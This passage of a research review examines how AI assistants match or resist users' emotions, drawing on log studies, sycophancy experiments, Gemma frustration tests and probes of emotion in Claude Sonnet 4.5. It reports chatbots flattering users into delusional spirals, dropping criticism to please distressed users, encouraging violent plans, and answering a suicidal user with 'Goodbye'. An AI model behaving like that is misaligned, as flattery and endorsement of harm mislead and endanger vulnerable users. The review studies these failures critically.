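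Experiments offer better evidence because the experimenter chooses one person's mood, so we know which way the influence ran. In *The Ripple Effect* (2002), Sigal Barsade placed a trained actor in small groups of business students who had to agree how to divide imaginary bonus money. The actor behaved pleasantly or unpleasantly, with high or low energy. The other members' moods moved toward the actor's, and groups with a pleasant actor cooperated better and had less conflict. But the students weren't distressed to begin with, and frightened people may be harder to cheer up.

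Appearing calm can also backfire when a person is hiding emotion. In *The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression*, Butler, Egloff and colleagues (2003) asked pairs of women who were strangers to discuss an upsetting topic. They secretly told one woman in some pairs to hide her emotions, and one woman in others to think about the topic in a less upsetting way. When a woman hid her emotions, the conversation went less well and her partner's blood pressure rose more. Neither happened when a woman calmed herself by thinking about the topic differently.

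Presumably the women who had calmed themselves still responded to what their partners said, while those who were hiding their feelings had little attention left for it. If so, the lack of response caused the stress, and a listener can be calm without causing any. We can't confirm that an assistant is hiding feelings, but a reply such as "I understand. Here are your options" may look the same to the user as a face that doesn't move.

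Other experimenters varied what the listener said. Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, had people watch a distressing film and then talk about it with a listener who either offered comfort and sympathy or helped them see the film differently. Comfort brought the two people closer, but only seeing the film differently reduced distress.

Batenburg and Das (2014) ran a similar experiment in an online chat about stressful events in people's own lives, which is much closer to a conversation with an assistant. Messages that suggested a different view of the event reduced negative emotion, while comforting messages did no better than no reply. The benefit appeared only among people who had described the event emotionally, so even here the listener may need to let the person express the feeling first. Both experiments measured only short-term effects. Neither varied the tone while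 holding the content fixed, so we can't say how calm the helpful messages had to sound.

There is also some evidence that people feel less stress when someone shares their fear. Townsend, Kim and Mesquita (2014), in *Are You Feeling What I'm Feeling?*, had pairs of people wait together before each gave a speech. Among people who found the prospect threatening, those whose partner felt similarly showed less stress than those whose partner felt differently. This is a correlation, because the experimenters didn't assign the feelings. It's also a special case, because both people had to give a speech. An assistant doesn't face the same threat as a user who has to retake a statistics exam, so saying "I'm scared too" would offer false comfort at best.

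### When to share a mood and when to stay steady

The evidence for sharing a mood is strongest when the mood is good. Positive emotion passed between the speakers in the successful hostage negotiations, and Barsade's groups worked better when they caught a pleasant mood. The research on couples doesn't suggest that returning a partner's happiness does any harm. These findings give little support for a flat reply to good news. However, a user can be happy about a bad plan, such as quitting a job to rely on a lottery system, and nobody in these studies had to decide whether to share that kind of happiness.

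When two speakers are angry with each other, the evidence supports staying steady better than matching the other person's emotion. Levenson and Gottman's findings on unhappy couples and Bowen and colleagues' recordings of couples both suggest that matching in a quarrel is at best a neutral sign. If a user is furious with an assistant over a wrong answer, it doesn't help for the assistant to get annoyed as well. There is also reason to stay steadier when a user repeatedly complains about the same problem, though that evidence comes from children's and teenagers' reports about their friendships, not from single conversations.

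For a person who is upset about something else, the findings favour a mixture of sympathy and reframing. Butler and colleagues' experiment counts against showing no emotion, and the experiments on reframing count against only sympathising. It seems sensible to acknowledge the feeling first and then offer another way to look at the situation, but this order is an inference from separate experiments, since none of them compared the two orders.

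The evidence is weakest for acute panic expressed in writing. The text service worked with people in crisis, but its findings on perspective are correlational and concern pronouns, tense and positive wording, not agitation. The experiments used strangers, films and past events. None of this work shows whether a frightened student would prefer a reply with an arousal of 0.3 or 0.5, or whether the preferred reply would leave them calmer an hour later.

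## Evidence from logs of people using chatbots

Logs record how chatbots respond to people outside experiments. Researchers have used screenshots users posted online, conversations users agreed to share, chat histories from people who came to harm, and private conversations that AI companies analysed automatically. Most of this work measured style, flattery or the user's mood alone. The main exception, a study of companion chatbots, compared both speakers' emotions turn by turn.

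### Companion chatbots on Reddit

Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, act as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Chu and colleagues collected screenshots of conversations with these chatbots that people posted on Reddit between January 2022 and December 2023. A model that can read images extracted the text and labelled each message as the user's or the chatbot's, with about 90% accuracy on a sample of 200 screenshots. The resulting dataset has over 30,000 dialogues with a median of five turns, so a typical one contains only two or three chatbot replies.

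The average similarity between the users' turns and the replies was 0.46, but this figure has no proper baseline. The tracking slopes for the eight emotions that the GoEmotions classifier scored are therefore more informative.

| Emotion | Tracking slope | Chatbots' average score compared with users' |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.333 | higher |
| Love | 0.308 | no clear difference |
| Optimism | 0.191 | higher |
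| Sadness | 0.166 | higher |
| Disgust | 0.118 | lower |
| Anger | 0.113 | lower |
| Fear | 0.089 | no clear difference |
| Surprise | 0.068 | no clear difference |

All the slopes are positive, so the chatbots followed their users' emotions to some extent. They followed joy, love and optimism more than any unpleasant emotion. Chu and colleagues link the size of the slopes to arousal, treating joy as an excited emotion and sadness as a subdued one. But sadness has a steeper slope than anger or fear, so valence fits the order better. The classifier may also be worse at detecting fear and surprise, which would make those slopes look flatter than they are.

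The chatbots' high joy scores may come partly from how these characters write. They often narrate their own actions, and their most distinctive words included "smile" and "smirk". A classifier could count a character's smile as joy even if the rest of the message has a different mood.

### Whether the chatbots amplified emotion

Chu and colleagues conclude that chatbots "amplify affective signals", based mainly on how the chatbots replied to emotional spikes, meaning user messages that scored above 0.5 for an emotion. For all eight emotions, these replies tended to score above the chatbot's own average.

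Any chatbot with a positive slope would tend to pass that test, even if its emotion score barely changed. Suppose a user's anger score jumps from 0.1 to 0.8, and the chatbot's usual score is 0.05. With a slope of 0.113, the reply should score about 0.13. The test counts this as escalation because it is above the chatbot's average, even though it is far below the user's 0.8. The results therefore fit damped tracking, in which replies follow the user's emotion over a much smaller range, at least as well as they fit amplification.

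Random classifier errors in the users' scores flatten the slopes, so the real slopes are probably steeper. For the real anger slope to be 1, though, the errors would have to vary nearly eight times as much as the users' real anger. For joy, they would only have to vary twice as much, so it is harder to rule out that the chatbots fully matched their users' joy. The scores also measure the classifier's confidence, so a reply can score higher than the user's message without being more intense.

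Some replies clearly escalated. When one user swore at a chatbot, it screamed back in capital letters. Other replies showed too little emotion. When a user wrote that they had nothing to live for and planned to end their life that night, the chatbot answered "Goodbye". The second reply is much worse, but a measure based only on heated wording would miss it.

These examples also show a problem with the sample, because people choose which screenshots to post, and a dramatic reply is a good reason to post one. If users posted the outbursts but not the bland answers, the slopes would be steeper on Reddit than in ordinary use. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection overrepresents extreme exchanges. When they sorted the comments under posts with harmful chatbot messages, humour and entertainment was the most common theme, at about 25%. Some of the dialogues are also role play, in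 which the user may have asked for an angry character.

It isn't clear who set the tone, either. Chu and colleagues report that users were the first to cross the 0.5 threshold for seven of the eight emotions, and infer that chatbots mostly react. Yet in their counts for the second and fourth turns, chatbots crossed it first more often than users for every emotion. For joy in the second turn, for example, chatbots crossed it first in 1,749 dialogues and users in 504. Neither set of counts establishes who set the tone, because turns are numbered across both speakers. If the user wrote the first message in a screenshot, the second is usually the chatbot's, so the counts may largely reflect whose turn it was. Either speaker could also have crossed the threshold before the screenshot began.

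### Style matching in ChatGPT conversations

Larger and more ordinary logs are available for style matching. WildChat is a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share. Blevins sampled up to 5,000 conversations from WildChat in each of eight languages, all with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For comparison, Blevins applied the same directional measure to English conversations between people, using DailyDialog (everyday conversations for language learners) and a collection of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

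| Speaker being scored | Average over nine function-word classes | Negations | Common nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to its user | 0.068 | 0.213 | 0.442 |
| User, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.081 | 0.141 |
| People in DailyDialog | 0.036 | -0.005 | 0.132 |
| People asking for help with Ubuntu | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.104 |
| People giving help with Ubuntu | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.103 |

ChatGPT adapted its function words more than its users did and more than the people in either comparison. In the other seven languages, its average was between 0.048 and 0.135, well above the users' average in each. The gap is widest for nouns, but the noun scores mostly reflect topic, since an assistant can hardly answer a question about an invoice without writing "invoice".

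Blevins concludes that people adapt to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to each other. The averages support this, but ChatGPT's long replies create a ceiling that may lower the users' score, so users could be adapting more to ChatGPT than people do to each other. The users' score for negations already suggests a difference, since people in the other two collections showed no reliable convergence on them.

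Chen and colleagues also used WildChat, but chose 1,319 English conversations with GPT-4o that had at least five exchanges. GPT-4o's first reply was closer by 0.171 to its user's message than to a random one. Over the next ten replies, this difference averaged 0.068, with no upward or downward trend. The model adapted most in its first reply, perhaps because an opening message usually sets out the task and the model has little else to respond to.

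The users' advantage averaged 0.037 over their first ten replies to the model and grew by about 0.004 per turn, which would take it from roughly 0.02 to a little over 0.05. Only two of the ten word classes, "you" words and "I" words, accounted for the growth, and both effects were small. The growth was limited to conversations that didn't fit a category such as coding, creative writing or factual questions. Similarity rose in only 50.2% of individual conversations, so a tester who looked at a single one would have almost no chance of seeing the trend.

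Blevins found no such trend. Ten of the 32 trend lines for the eight languages were statistically significant, but some of those rose and others fell. With function words, for instance, both speakers adapted more over time in Russian and less in Portuguese. The findings disagree mainly because the studies used different measures, since a directional score can stay steady while similarity grows. The samples also differ. Blevins included conversations with only two exchanges, which have little room for a trend, and averaged over classes in which Chen and colleagues found no growth either.

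A third study doesn't show that similarity grew, though it reports convergence. In *Communication Accommodation Between Large Language Models and Users Across Cultures*, Chang and Wang (2025) analysed 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They reported stronger convergence over time for 59% of the 98 features with significant results. They counted a feature as converging if its trend was larger than the trend for the aggregate score. That score is close to the features' own average, so we might expect about half of them to pass this test whether or not similarity grew. Their features also mix emotional words with grammatical ones, which hides any difference between matching in mood and matching in style.

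*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* (2026), the largest of these studies, separates meaning from style but doesn't separate out mood. It covers 148,484 conversations with AI from mainland China and Hong Kong. The user and the AI converged in meaning in about 77% of conversations but diverged in language in about 57%, and the AI did more of the adapting. Both can easily happen in the same conversation. For example, a user who types "resit when" and gets three paragraphs about resit dates shares a topic with the assistant but very little style.

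The 57% is less surprising given the almost even split that Chen and colleagues found. If similarity moved up and down at random, about half of conversations would end with the speakers further apart. The Chinese result also varied with emoji use, sentence length and how closely the conversation stuck to a topic, so a single average would hide these differences. Across all these logs, the most consistent finding is that the model adapts its wording more than the user does. Word counts of this kind can't show whether it also adapts its emotional tone more.

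### Elation and delusional spirals

It can be worse for a chatbot to match a user's excitement than their distress. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had been psychologically harmful, according to them or their families. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. Nine included invented scientific theories, such as ideas about faster-than-light travel.

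A language model labelled each message with codes that the researchers had developed by reading the logs. Its labels matched the majority of human raters in 77.9% of the cases they checked. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that their insight was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

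Moore and colleagues had no comparison group, so we don't know how often chatbots praise other users like this. They recruited people because something had gone wrong, many through a support group, so the figure shouldn't be taken as typical. Their codes also describe what a message does and don't score its valence or arousal. A register score might rate the sentence about intellectual property as only mildly positive because it is fairly calm, but the sentence gives the user a reason to be much more excited in the next message.

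Sharing a user's distress without agreeing with them is easier than sharing their joy about an idea without agreeing, because that joy usually depends on the idea being good. An assistant can write "That's a frightening thought" to a student who fears being thrown out of university without accepting that it will happen. But if a user announces that they have disproved Einstein, replying "That's incredible!" both shares their mood and endorses the claim. The same reply would be fine for a student who had passed a resit, because the student did pass.

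Distress is unpleasant, so a user has some reason to notice when a conversation is making it worse and to complain or leave. An elated user has no such reason and may rate the replies highly and keep talking, while each reply can add new grounds for excitement. In the logs, attributions of grand significance were among the seven codes most strongly linked to a conversation continuing for longer. This is a correlation, and people who already believed they had made a great discovery would probably have talked for longer anyway. Still, neither the user's satisfaction nor the length of the conversation is a safe sign that the emotional tone was right.

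The same logs contain responses to distress and anger. Moore and colleagues checked by hand every message that the model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 messages with suicidal thoughts and 82 with violent thoughts.

| Chatbot's response | To suicidal thoughts | To violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
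| Encouraged or facilitated the harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

One passage in the paper gives the last figure as 17%, which may be a mistake, since 17% is also the share of cases in which the chatbots discouraged violence. Whichever figure is correct, the chatbots acknowledged the feelings about equally often in the two situations, but they were much less likely to oppose a plan to hurt someone else. A measure of how well they recognised emotion would not have shown this difference.

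*Characterizing the spiral*, a 2026 review, lists a chatbot's imitation of the user's words and sentence structure as a possible mechanism for delusions, partly because there is evidence that models match the style of their conversation partners. The link between imitation and delusions is speculative so far. Moore and colleagues coded praise, claims of sentience and similar content, but didn't test whether chatbots that copied a user's style did more harm than those that kept their own.

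### How users' moods change over a conversation

AI companies have far more conversations than outside researchers do, and some have tracked how users' moods changed during them. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) began with about 4.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude. An automated classifier picked out 131,484 in which people wanted advice, coaching, counselling or companionship, or engaged in romantic or sexual role play.

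To analyze mood, Anthropic excluded role play and used conversations with at least six user messages. A model rated the sentiment of the user's first three and last three messages on a five-point scale from -1 to +1. On average, people ended slightly more positive than they began. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) adds that the most common result was no change and that large swings in either direction were rare.

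Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude generally doesn't reinforce negative moods, and the absence of a large group who got steadily gloomier gives that reading some support. The small rise is weaker evidence because, as Anthropic points out, people tend to describe a problem first and then discuss it in more neutral language. The student with the failed exam would probably sound calmer once the conversation reached resit dates, even with a mediocre assistant. People who start a conversation at a very bad moment are also likely to sound better later, whatever the reply. To separate these effects from Claude's own, Anthropic would have needed a comparison, such as similar users talking to a friend or to a different version of Claude.

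The study also scored only the user's messages, so it can't show whether users improved more when Claude matched their mood or when it stayed calm. The classifier was only 67.6% accurate on a standard set of tweets labelled positive, negative or neutral. Its errors matter less for an average over many thousands of conversations than for any single one.

Anthropic instructed the classifier to rate how the user expresses sentiment and to ignore the subject, which is close to the definition of emotional register. One example in the instructions is "I feel such peace thinking about death", which the classifier should rate as positive. That score is correct for the wording, but it means a rise in valence can reveal little about whether a conversation is going well. A user who became steadily more thrilled about a delusion would also count as improving. Anthropic excluded delusions from the study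 and called them a critical area for separate work.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automatic classifiers on over 3 million conversations, mostly to study people who talked to ChatGPT by voice. Some classifiers checked the user's messages for signs such as a request for support, and others checked the assistant's messages for signs such as pet names or mirroring. These yes-or-no labels can show that an assistant was affectionate, but not how far its tone was from the user's.

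Most people rarely or never triggered the classifiers. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most triggered them in very few of their conversations, while a small number did so in more than half. An average over all users would hide the people for whom emotional tone matters most. Over time, most heavy users showed little change or a decline in these emotional signs, and a small group showed a rise.

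Phang and colleagues couldn't say whether ChatGPT's behaviour had caused the rise. The assistant's affection might have made users more attached, or the assistant might have been responding to users who were already attached. Something outside the conversation, such as a bereavement, could also explain both the affection and the attachment. They therefore ran a separate trial in which they assigned each of 981 people a version of ChatGPT.

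The same difficulty applies to every log in this section. If users feel better after replies that match their mood, the matching may have helped, or users already recovering may have written messages that are easier to match. Logs also rarely contain the user's own account of how they felt. Phang and colleagues could link survey answers to conversations for only around 400 people, and the survey asked about their general view of ChatGPT, not their mood after a particular reply.

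### Older logs and newer models

The results also depend on which model produced the logs, and most of these models are old. The Reddit screenshots end in 2023, and the two WildChat studies cover GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the delusional-spiral logs, 81.0% of conversations were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 also flattered users, but they had too little data to tell whether GPT-5 was better or worse.

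There is evidence that sycophancy, a related habit, can change quickly. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic grader to look for sycophancy in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. The grader flagged 9% of the conversations overall, but 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't.

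Anthropic then used the patterns behind these failures to train newer models. It tested them by having them continue, from partway through, real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic notes that many things change between versions, so it can't attribute the whole improvement to this training.

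A model could stop agreeing with angry users and still sound angry, so less sycophancy doesn't necessarily mean less emotional matching. But if agreement can halve between two versions, a tracking slope from 2023 may no longer hold. New logs alone wouldn't show whether the model's matching had changed, since people may bring different problems to a new model or write to it differently. A fair comparison would give the old and new models the same user messages.

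## Experiments on language models

In a log, the user chooses the tone, so we can't tell how the same assistant would have answered the same request written in a different tone. In an experiment, researchers can control what the user writes and compare the replies. They can also change the model by retraining it or altering its internal activity while it writes. Few experiments of either kind have scored the emotional tone of the replies. Most measured style, the position a reply takes, or the model's own frustration.

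### Models that take over one side of a conversation

Blevins and colleagues had language models take over one speaker's part in existing conversations from the sixth turn, then compared the models with the people they replaced. The conversations came from film scripts, radio interviews and DailyDialog. The researchers used eight Gemma 3 models from Google and eight Llama 3 models from Meta. Half of the sixteen were pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, and the other half were the same models after instruction tuning, further training in answering requests.

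Sixteen models and three sources gave 48 comparisons. In 79.2% of them, the model reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than the person had. The model matched the previous turn's length more closely than the person had in 62.5% of comparisons and repeated more names in 35.4%. It matched the use of function words, such as articles or pronouns, more closely than the person had in 10.4% to 56.25% of comparisons, depending on the class of word. The models therefore exceeded people more consistently in repeating words than in matching grammatical style. The figure for length is less certain because the researchers cut replies off at 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the average turn in the radio interviews was about 48 words long.

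Instruction tuning mostly reduced convergence. The exception was names, which the instruction-tuned models repeated more often than people did. Part of the reduction may come from habits unrelated to the other speaker. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model used more conjunctions than the human speaker in 47.0% of its replies, so it often sounded unlike the previous turn regardless of what that turn contained. In accommodation theory, keeping one's own style in this way is called maintenance rather than divergence.

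Blevins and colleagues suspect that pretrained models converge because they learn from documents that often have a single author, in which each sentence tends to resemble the one before. They also found that the models could distinguish between two speakers, since on most measures a model's first reply was more like the earlier turns of the speaker it was replacing than those of the other speaker, as a person's reply is.

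None of these measures concerns emotion, but copied words such as "nightmare" can make two messages' word-list scores similar. A tester who finds that an assistant's valence follows the user's should therefore check how much of the match remains after removing the words both used.

### One question in three tones

A more direct approach is to ask the same question in different tones. In *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) wrote negative, neutral and positive versions of 52 questions and put all 156 to GPT-4. The model then rated each of its own answers as negative, neutral or positive.

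| Version of the question | Negative answers | Neutral answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11.5% | 53.8% | 34.6% |
| Neutral | 11.5% | 73.1% | 15.4% |
| Positive | 1.9% | 48.1% | 50.0% |

Bardol calls the first row "emotional rebound", meaning that GPT-4 answers a negative user in a neutral or positive tone. The abstract gives different figures for negative questions (about 14% negative, 58% neutral and 28% positive), but these are the shares for all 156 answers. The overall counts also don't match the table, which implies 13 negative and 52 positive answers rather than 21 and 44.

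The larger problem is that the ratings measure the position an answer takes, not its emotional tone. One negative question was "It's dubious to say that coffee improves concentration. Don't you think so?" GPT-4 then had to rate whether its answer took an affirmative, negative or neutral position. A "positive" answer could simply be that coffee does improve concentration. Doubting or confirming that claim isn't the same as expressing distress or cheerfulness, so the table can't show how GPT-4's emotional tone responds to the user's.

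Bardol's experiment may show that GPT-4 tends to agree with leading questions. The positive versions took the form "It's obvious that ..., isn't it?", and GPT-4 gave affirmative answers to half of them, compared with 15.4% of the neutral versions. But Bardol collected only one answer to each version, with a setting that makes answers vary from run to run, so a repeat could give noticeably different percentages. On sensitive topics such as justice, 67% of the answers to negative questions were negative, compared with none of the answers to positive questions, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that tone stops mattering on those topics.

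Fundal and Bizzoni provide better evidence on tone because they scored the text itself. In the co-written stories they studied, the model's valence partly followed the person's, but the model's turns were 0.093 more positive on average. That difference is small, since the standard deviation between turns was about 0.4. An assistant answering a distressed user might behave differently from a co-author describing a distressed character.

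### Telling the model how the user feels

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the position a model takes, and uses newer models. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 200 Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. Each model first commented on each post as if a stranger had written it, then replied to it as the user's own message.

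In one post, a juror recognised the defendant as someone who had been a jerk at college, kept quiet about it, and pushed the other jurors during deliberations. A model called this conduct highly unethical when the juror was a stranger. When the juror was the user, the model mentioned only that jurors should be impartial. When it also had information that the user had been feeling sad, it wrote that some satisfaction was understandable.

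Across the posts, the models dropped between 27.7% (Claude) and 46.3% (Llama) of the critical judgments they had made about strangers. Adding a line that the user had recently been lonely raised this rate by another 12.9 percentage points on average. Distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8. On 400 posts about unpopular opinions, negative emotions tended to make models avoid taking a position rather than agree. GPT-4o went from disagreeing to taking no position 57.9 points more often when the user was distressed.

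These figures probably overstate the models' sycophancy. The prompt about a stranger asked for an evaluation, while the user's message came with no added instruction, so a model might have offered less criticism simply because it wasn't asked for any. The baseline also contained no personal information about the user. Any personal detail, even an unemotional one, might have made the replies gentler, which could explain why joy had an effect too. Still, loneliness had a clearly larger effect than joy, which suggests that the user's mood matters.

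Claude changed little when a background note described the user's mood. But when the user had disclosed distress in an earlier message, it dropped 16.0 points more of its criticism than without the disclosure. A tester who only describes the user's mood in a note could therefore miss a problem that appears when the user expresses it.

Li and colleagues deliberately measured the reply's position, not its tone. A reply that avoids criticising the juror would get the same score whether it was warm, flat or excited. Each test also consisted of a single final reply, so it couldn't show whether the criticism would return later in the conversation or fade further if the user objected.

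### Frustration that the user didn't express

An assistant's tone can also change because of how the conversation is going, even if the user's tone stays the same. *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) tested models from seven families on number puzzles that have no solution. In one, the model had to make 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without ever producing 150. After each attempt, a scripted user wrote something like "No, that's not right. Try again." A language model picked out the most negative phrase in each reply and rated its frustration from 0 to 10.

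Gemma 3 27B's average score for negative emotion rose from 1.5 in its first reply to 5.5 in its eighth. More than 70% of its eight-reply conversations contained strong negative emotion (a score of at least 5), compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. A typical Gemma reply with a score of 6 apologised for its "absolutely abysmal performance". Some of the highest-scoring replies turned into capital letters and rows of crying emojis.

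The scripted user never became more upset, so Gemma can't have been matching a change in the user's tone. Soligo and colleagues then varied the conversation to find out what caused the rise.

| Version of the puzzle conversation | Average frustration | Replies scoring at least 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated rejection | rises from 1.5 to 5.5 | over 70% of conversations |
| "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejection | stays near 1.7 | almost none |
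| Rejection, with Gemma's earlier replies hidden | rises from 1.7 to 3.4 | about 14% by the fifth reply |
| Rejection, with the whole history in one message | reaches 5.7 | 77% by the eighth reply |

Failing to solve the puzzle didn't raise Gemma's frustration by itself, since it stayed flat when the user only wrote "Continue". Rejection raised it even when Gemma couldn't see its earlier replies, but much less than when it could. Gemma was partly converging on its own earlier tone, because a language model reads the whole conversation, including its own replies, before writing the next one.

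This could easily mislead someone who measures emotional matching in real conversations. Suppose a user gets angrier each time an assistant gives a wrong answer, and the assistant sounds more frustrated each time the user rejects one. Both valence scores fall and the tracking slope is positive, even if the assistant isn't responding to the user's tone. To separate the effect of tone from the effect of rejection, a tester can keep the user's criticisms the same and change only their tone. If the assistant's valence falls just as far with calm criticism as with angry criticism, the fall isn't emotional matching.

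Replacing "Still wrong" with "Okay" doesn't fully separate tone from content, because it removes both the criticism and its slightly negative wording. The scoring method is also limited because it uses only the most negative phrase, which gives a long reply more chances to get a high score than a short one. Still, two judge models agreed well, with a correlation of 0.79, and the rise to 5.5 is far too large to come from a stray word such as "sorry".

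Differences in training seem to explain why Gemma behaves this way. When pretrained versions of Gemma and two other open models, Alibaba's Qwen and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, continued the same partial replies, their continuations contained broadly similar amounts of frustration. Instruction tuning increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. When the partial reply was still neutral, tuned Gemma added strong frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for pretrained Gemma and none for tuned Qwen or OLMo.

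Soligo and colleagues also trained most of the frustration out of Gemma. They used 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, each with one frustrated reply and one calm one, and trained Gemma to prefer the calm one. Across all their tests, the share of replies scoring at least 5 fell from 35% to 0.3%. Telling Gemma to stay calm worked less well, and 10.5% of replies still scored at least 5. The retrained model recovered poorly when it had to continue a reply that was already extremely frustrated, and 38% of its continuations still scored at least 5.

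Gemma's tone may also depend on the emotion in its input. Soligo and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wentao Xu and co-authors in which language models tended to move negative content toward neutral, but Gemma kept more of the negative emotion than the others. So Gemma may both follow negative emotion more closely than other models and drift into frustration when its input has none. A test of an assistant needs to report these problems separately because they call for different remedies.

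### Emotion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model's replies show how its tone changes, but not whether it distinguishes the user's emotion from the one it is about to express. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for this distinction inside Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They searched for patterns that correspond to emotions in the model's activations, the long list of numbers it computes at each token it reads or writes.

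The researchers started with 171 emotion words, such as "calm", "desperate" and "loving". For each one, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word or a direct synonym. The researchers then averaged Claude's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in unemotional text. This gave them a direction for each emotion, which is a particular combination of changes in the activations. A probe measures how strongly the activations point in that direction at any moment.

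The two axes along which the 171 directions varied most, in order, resembled valence and arousal. For the 45 emotions with published human ratings, position on the first axis correlated with valence at 0.81, and position on the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. We would expect this from Russell's circle if the model has learned from human writing.

The probes don't measure register as this report defines it, though. In one test, a user felt great because a painkiller had taken all their pain away, and asked for more. When the researchers raised the dose from a safe 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the "terrified" probe became more active. The user's wording was just as happy, so the probe was responding to the situation. A register score should be the same at both doses, even though a good reply would be very different.

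To separate the user's emotion from the assistant's, the researchers wrote eight messages whose tone should differ from that of a good reply. In one, the user says that chest pains are surely nothing to worry about. The probes' readings at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with their readings just before the reply. The later readings also predicted the emotion in the reply better (0.87) than the earlier ones did (0.59). These three correlations would barely be compatible if they came from the same data, so they may cover different sets of probes. Even so, they indicate that Claude prepares a tone of its own before it writes the first word. In all eight cases, the "loving" probe rose just before the reply.

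### Two speakers, two sets of directions

Sofroniew and colleagues then had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, giving each speaker a randomly chosen emotion. From these, they found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The directions for the current speaker were nearly the same whether the person or the assistant was speaking, but they were almost at right angles to the directions for the other speaker. Claude can therefore represent "the other speaker is afraid" without also representing "the current speaker is afraid", which an assistant must do to recognise panic without expressing it.

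The researchers tested the two sets by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it writes. The user's message was only "Hi, Claude." When they added fear as the current speaker's emotion, Claude wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. When they added fear as the other speaker's emotion, Claude told the user they were safe. When they added anger as the other speaker's emotion, Claude apologized. Some of the other steered replies made little sense, so these examples show that the two sets can have different effects, but they don't show how reliably this happens.

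In an appendix, the researchers compared the direction for each of the other speaker's emotions with the current speaker's directions. The direction for the other speaker's anger was closest to the current speaker's directions for sorry, guilty and docile. Fear was close to valiant and vigilant, but also to paranoid and afraid, so there may be some emotional contagion as well. Nervousness was closest to impatient, grumpy and irritated, and an assistant that responded to a nervous student in that way would probably make things worse.

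Sofroniew and colleagues then averaged the arousal of the similar directions, giving more weight to the most similar ones. When the other speaker's emotion was high in arousal, the current speaker's matching emotions tended to be low, and when it was low, they tended to be high (a correlation of -0.47). Valence showed no such relationship (0.07). They suggest that the model may regulate arousal by balancing an excited or depressed speaker. Such a model would lower its arousal as the student in the failed exam example became more agitated, whereas Version C keeps its arousal at 0.3.

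However, the correlation describes similarities between directions, not the wording of replies. Claude also wrote the dialogues, and may have written more convincing ones when the two assigned emotions were a natural pair, such as panic and calm, which could have produced the pattern. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such a bias would still reflect Claude's expectations about how people respond to each other. A direct test would score the arousal of Claude's replies to calm and agitated versions of the same message.

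Other researchers have found some similar results in other models, including open ones whose internal activity anyone can inspect. Sofroniew and colleagues cite Tigges and co-authors, who found a direction for positive and negative sentiment, and Wu and co-authors, who found emotions organised by valence and arousal. Soligo and colleagues used a different method to measure emotion inside Gemma, and found that their retraining had reduced it both internally and in the replies. These studies support the general idea that models represent emotions internally, but they don't replicate the separate directions for two speakers or the opposite movement in arousal, which Sofroniew and colleagues studied only in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

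### How training changed Claude's usual tone

The same probes showed that Anthropic's training after pretraining increased the model's activity for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" just before its replies, and reduced it for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". This moved its emotions toward lower valence and lower arousal. The shifts on neutral and emotionally charged questions were closely correlated (0.90).

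This looks more like a change in the assistant's usual tone than in how closely it follows the user. When a user called the assistant basically perfect, the pretrained version replied that it was flattered, while the finished version replied that the praise made it a bit uncomfortable. If the wording of its replies shifted in the same way, the register gap would change but the tracking slope might not. Instruction tuning increased expressed frustration in Gemma but reduced it in Qwen and OLMo, so testers shouldn't assume that all assistants start from the same neutral point.

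### What happens when a model becomes more loving or calm

Steering can also show whether an emotional tone affects what a reply says. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude messages in which users make very unlikely claims, and scored its replies for sycophancy and harshness. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction made Claude more sycophantic. Subtracting any of them made it less sycophantic but harsher.

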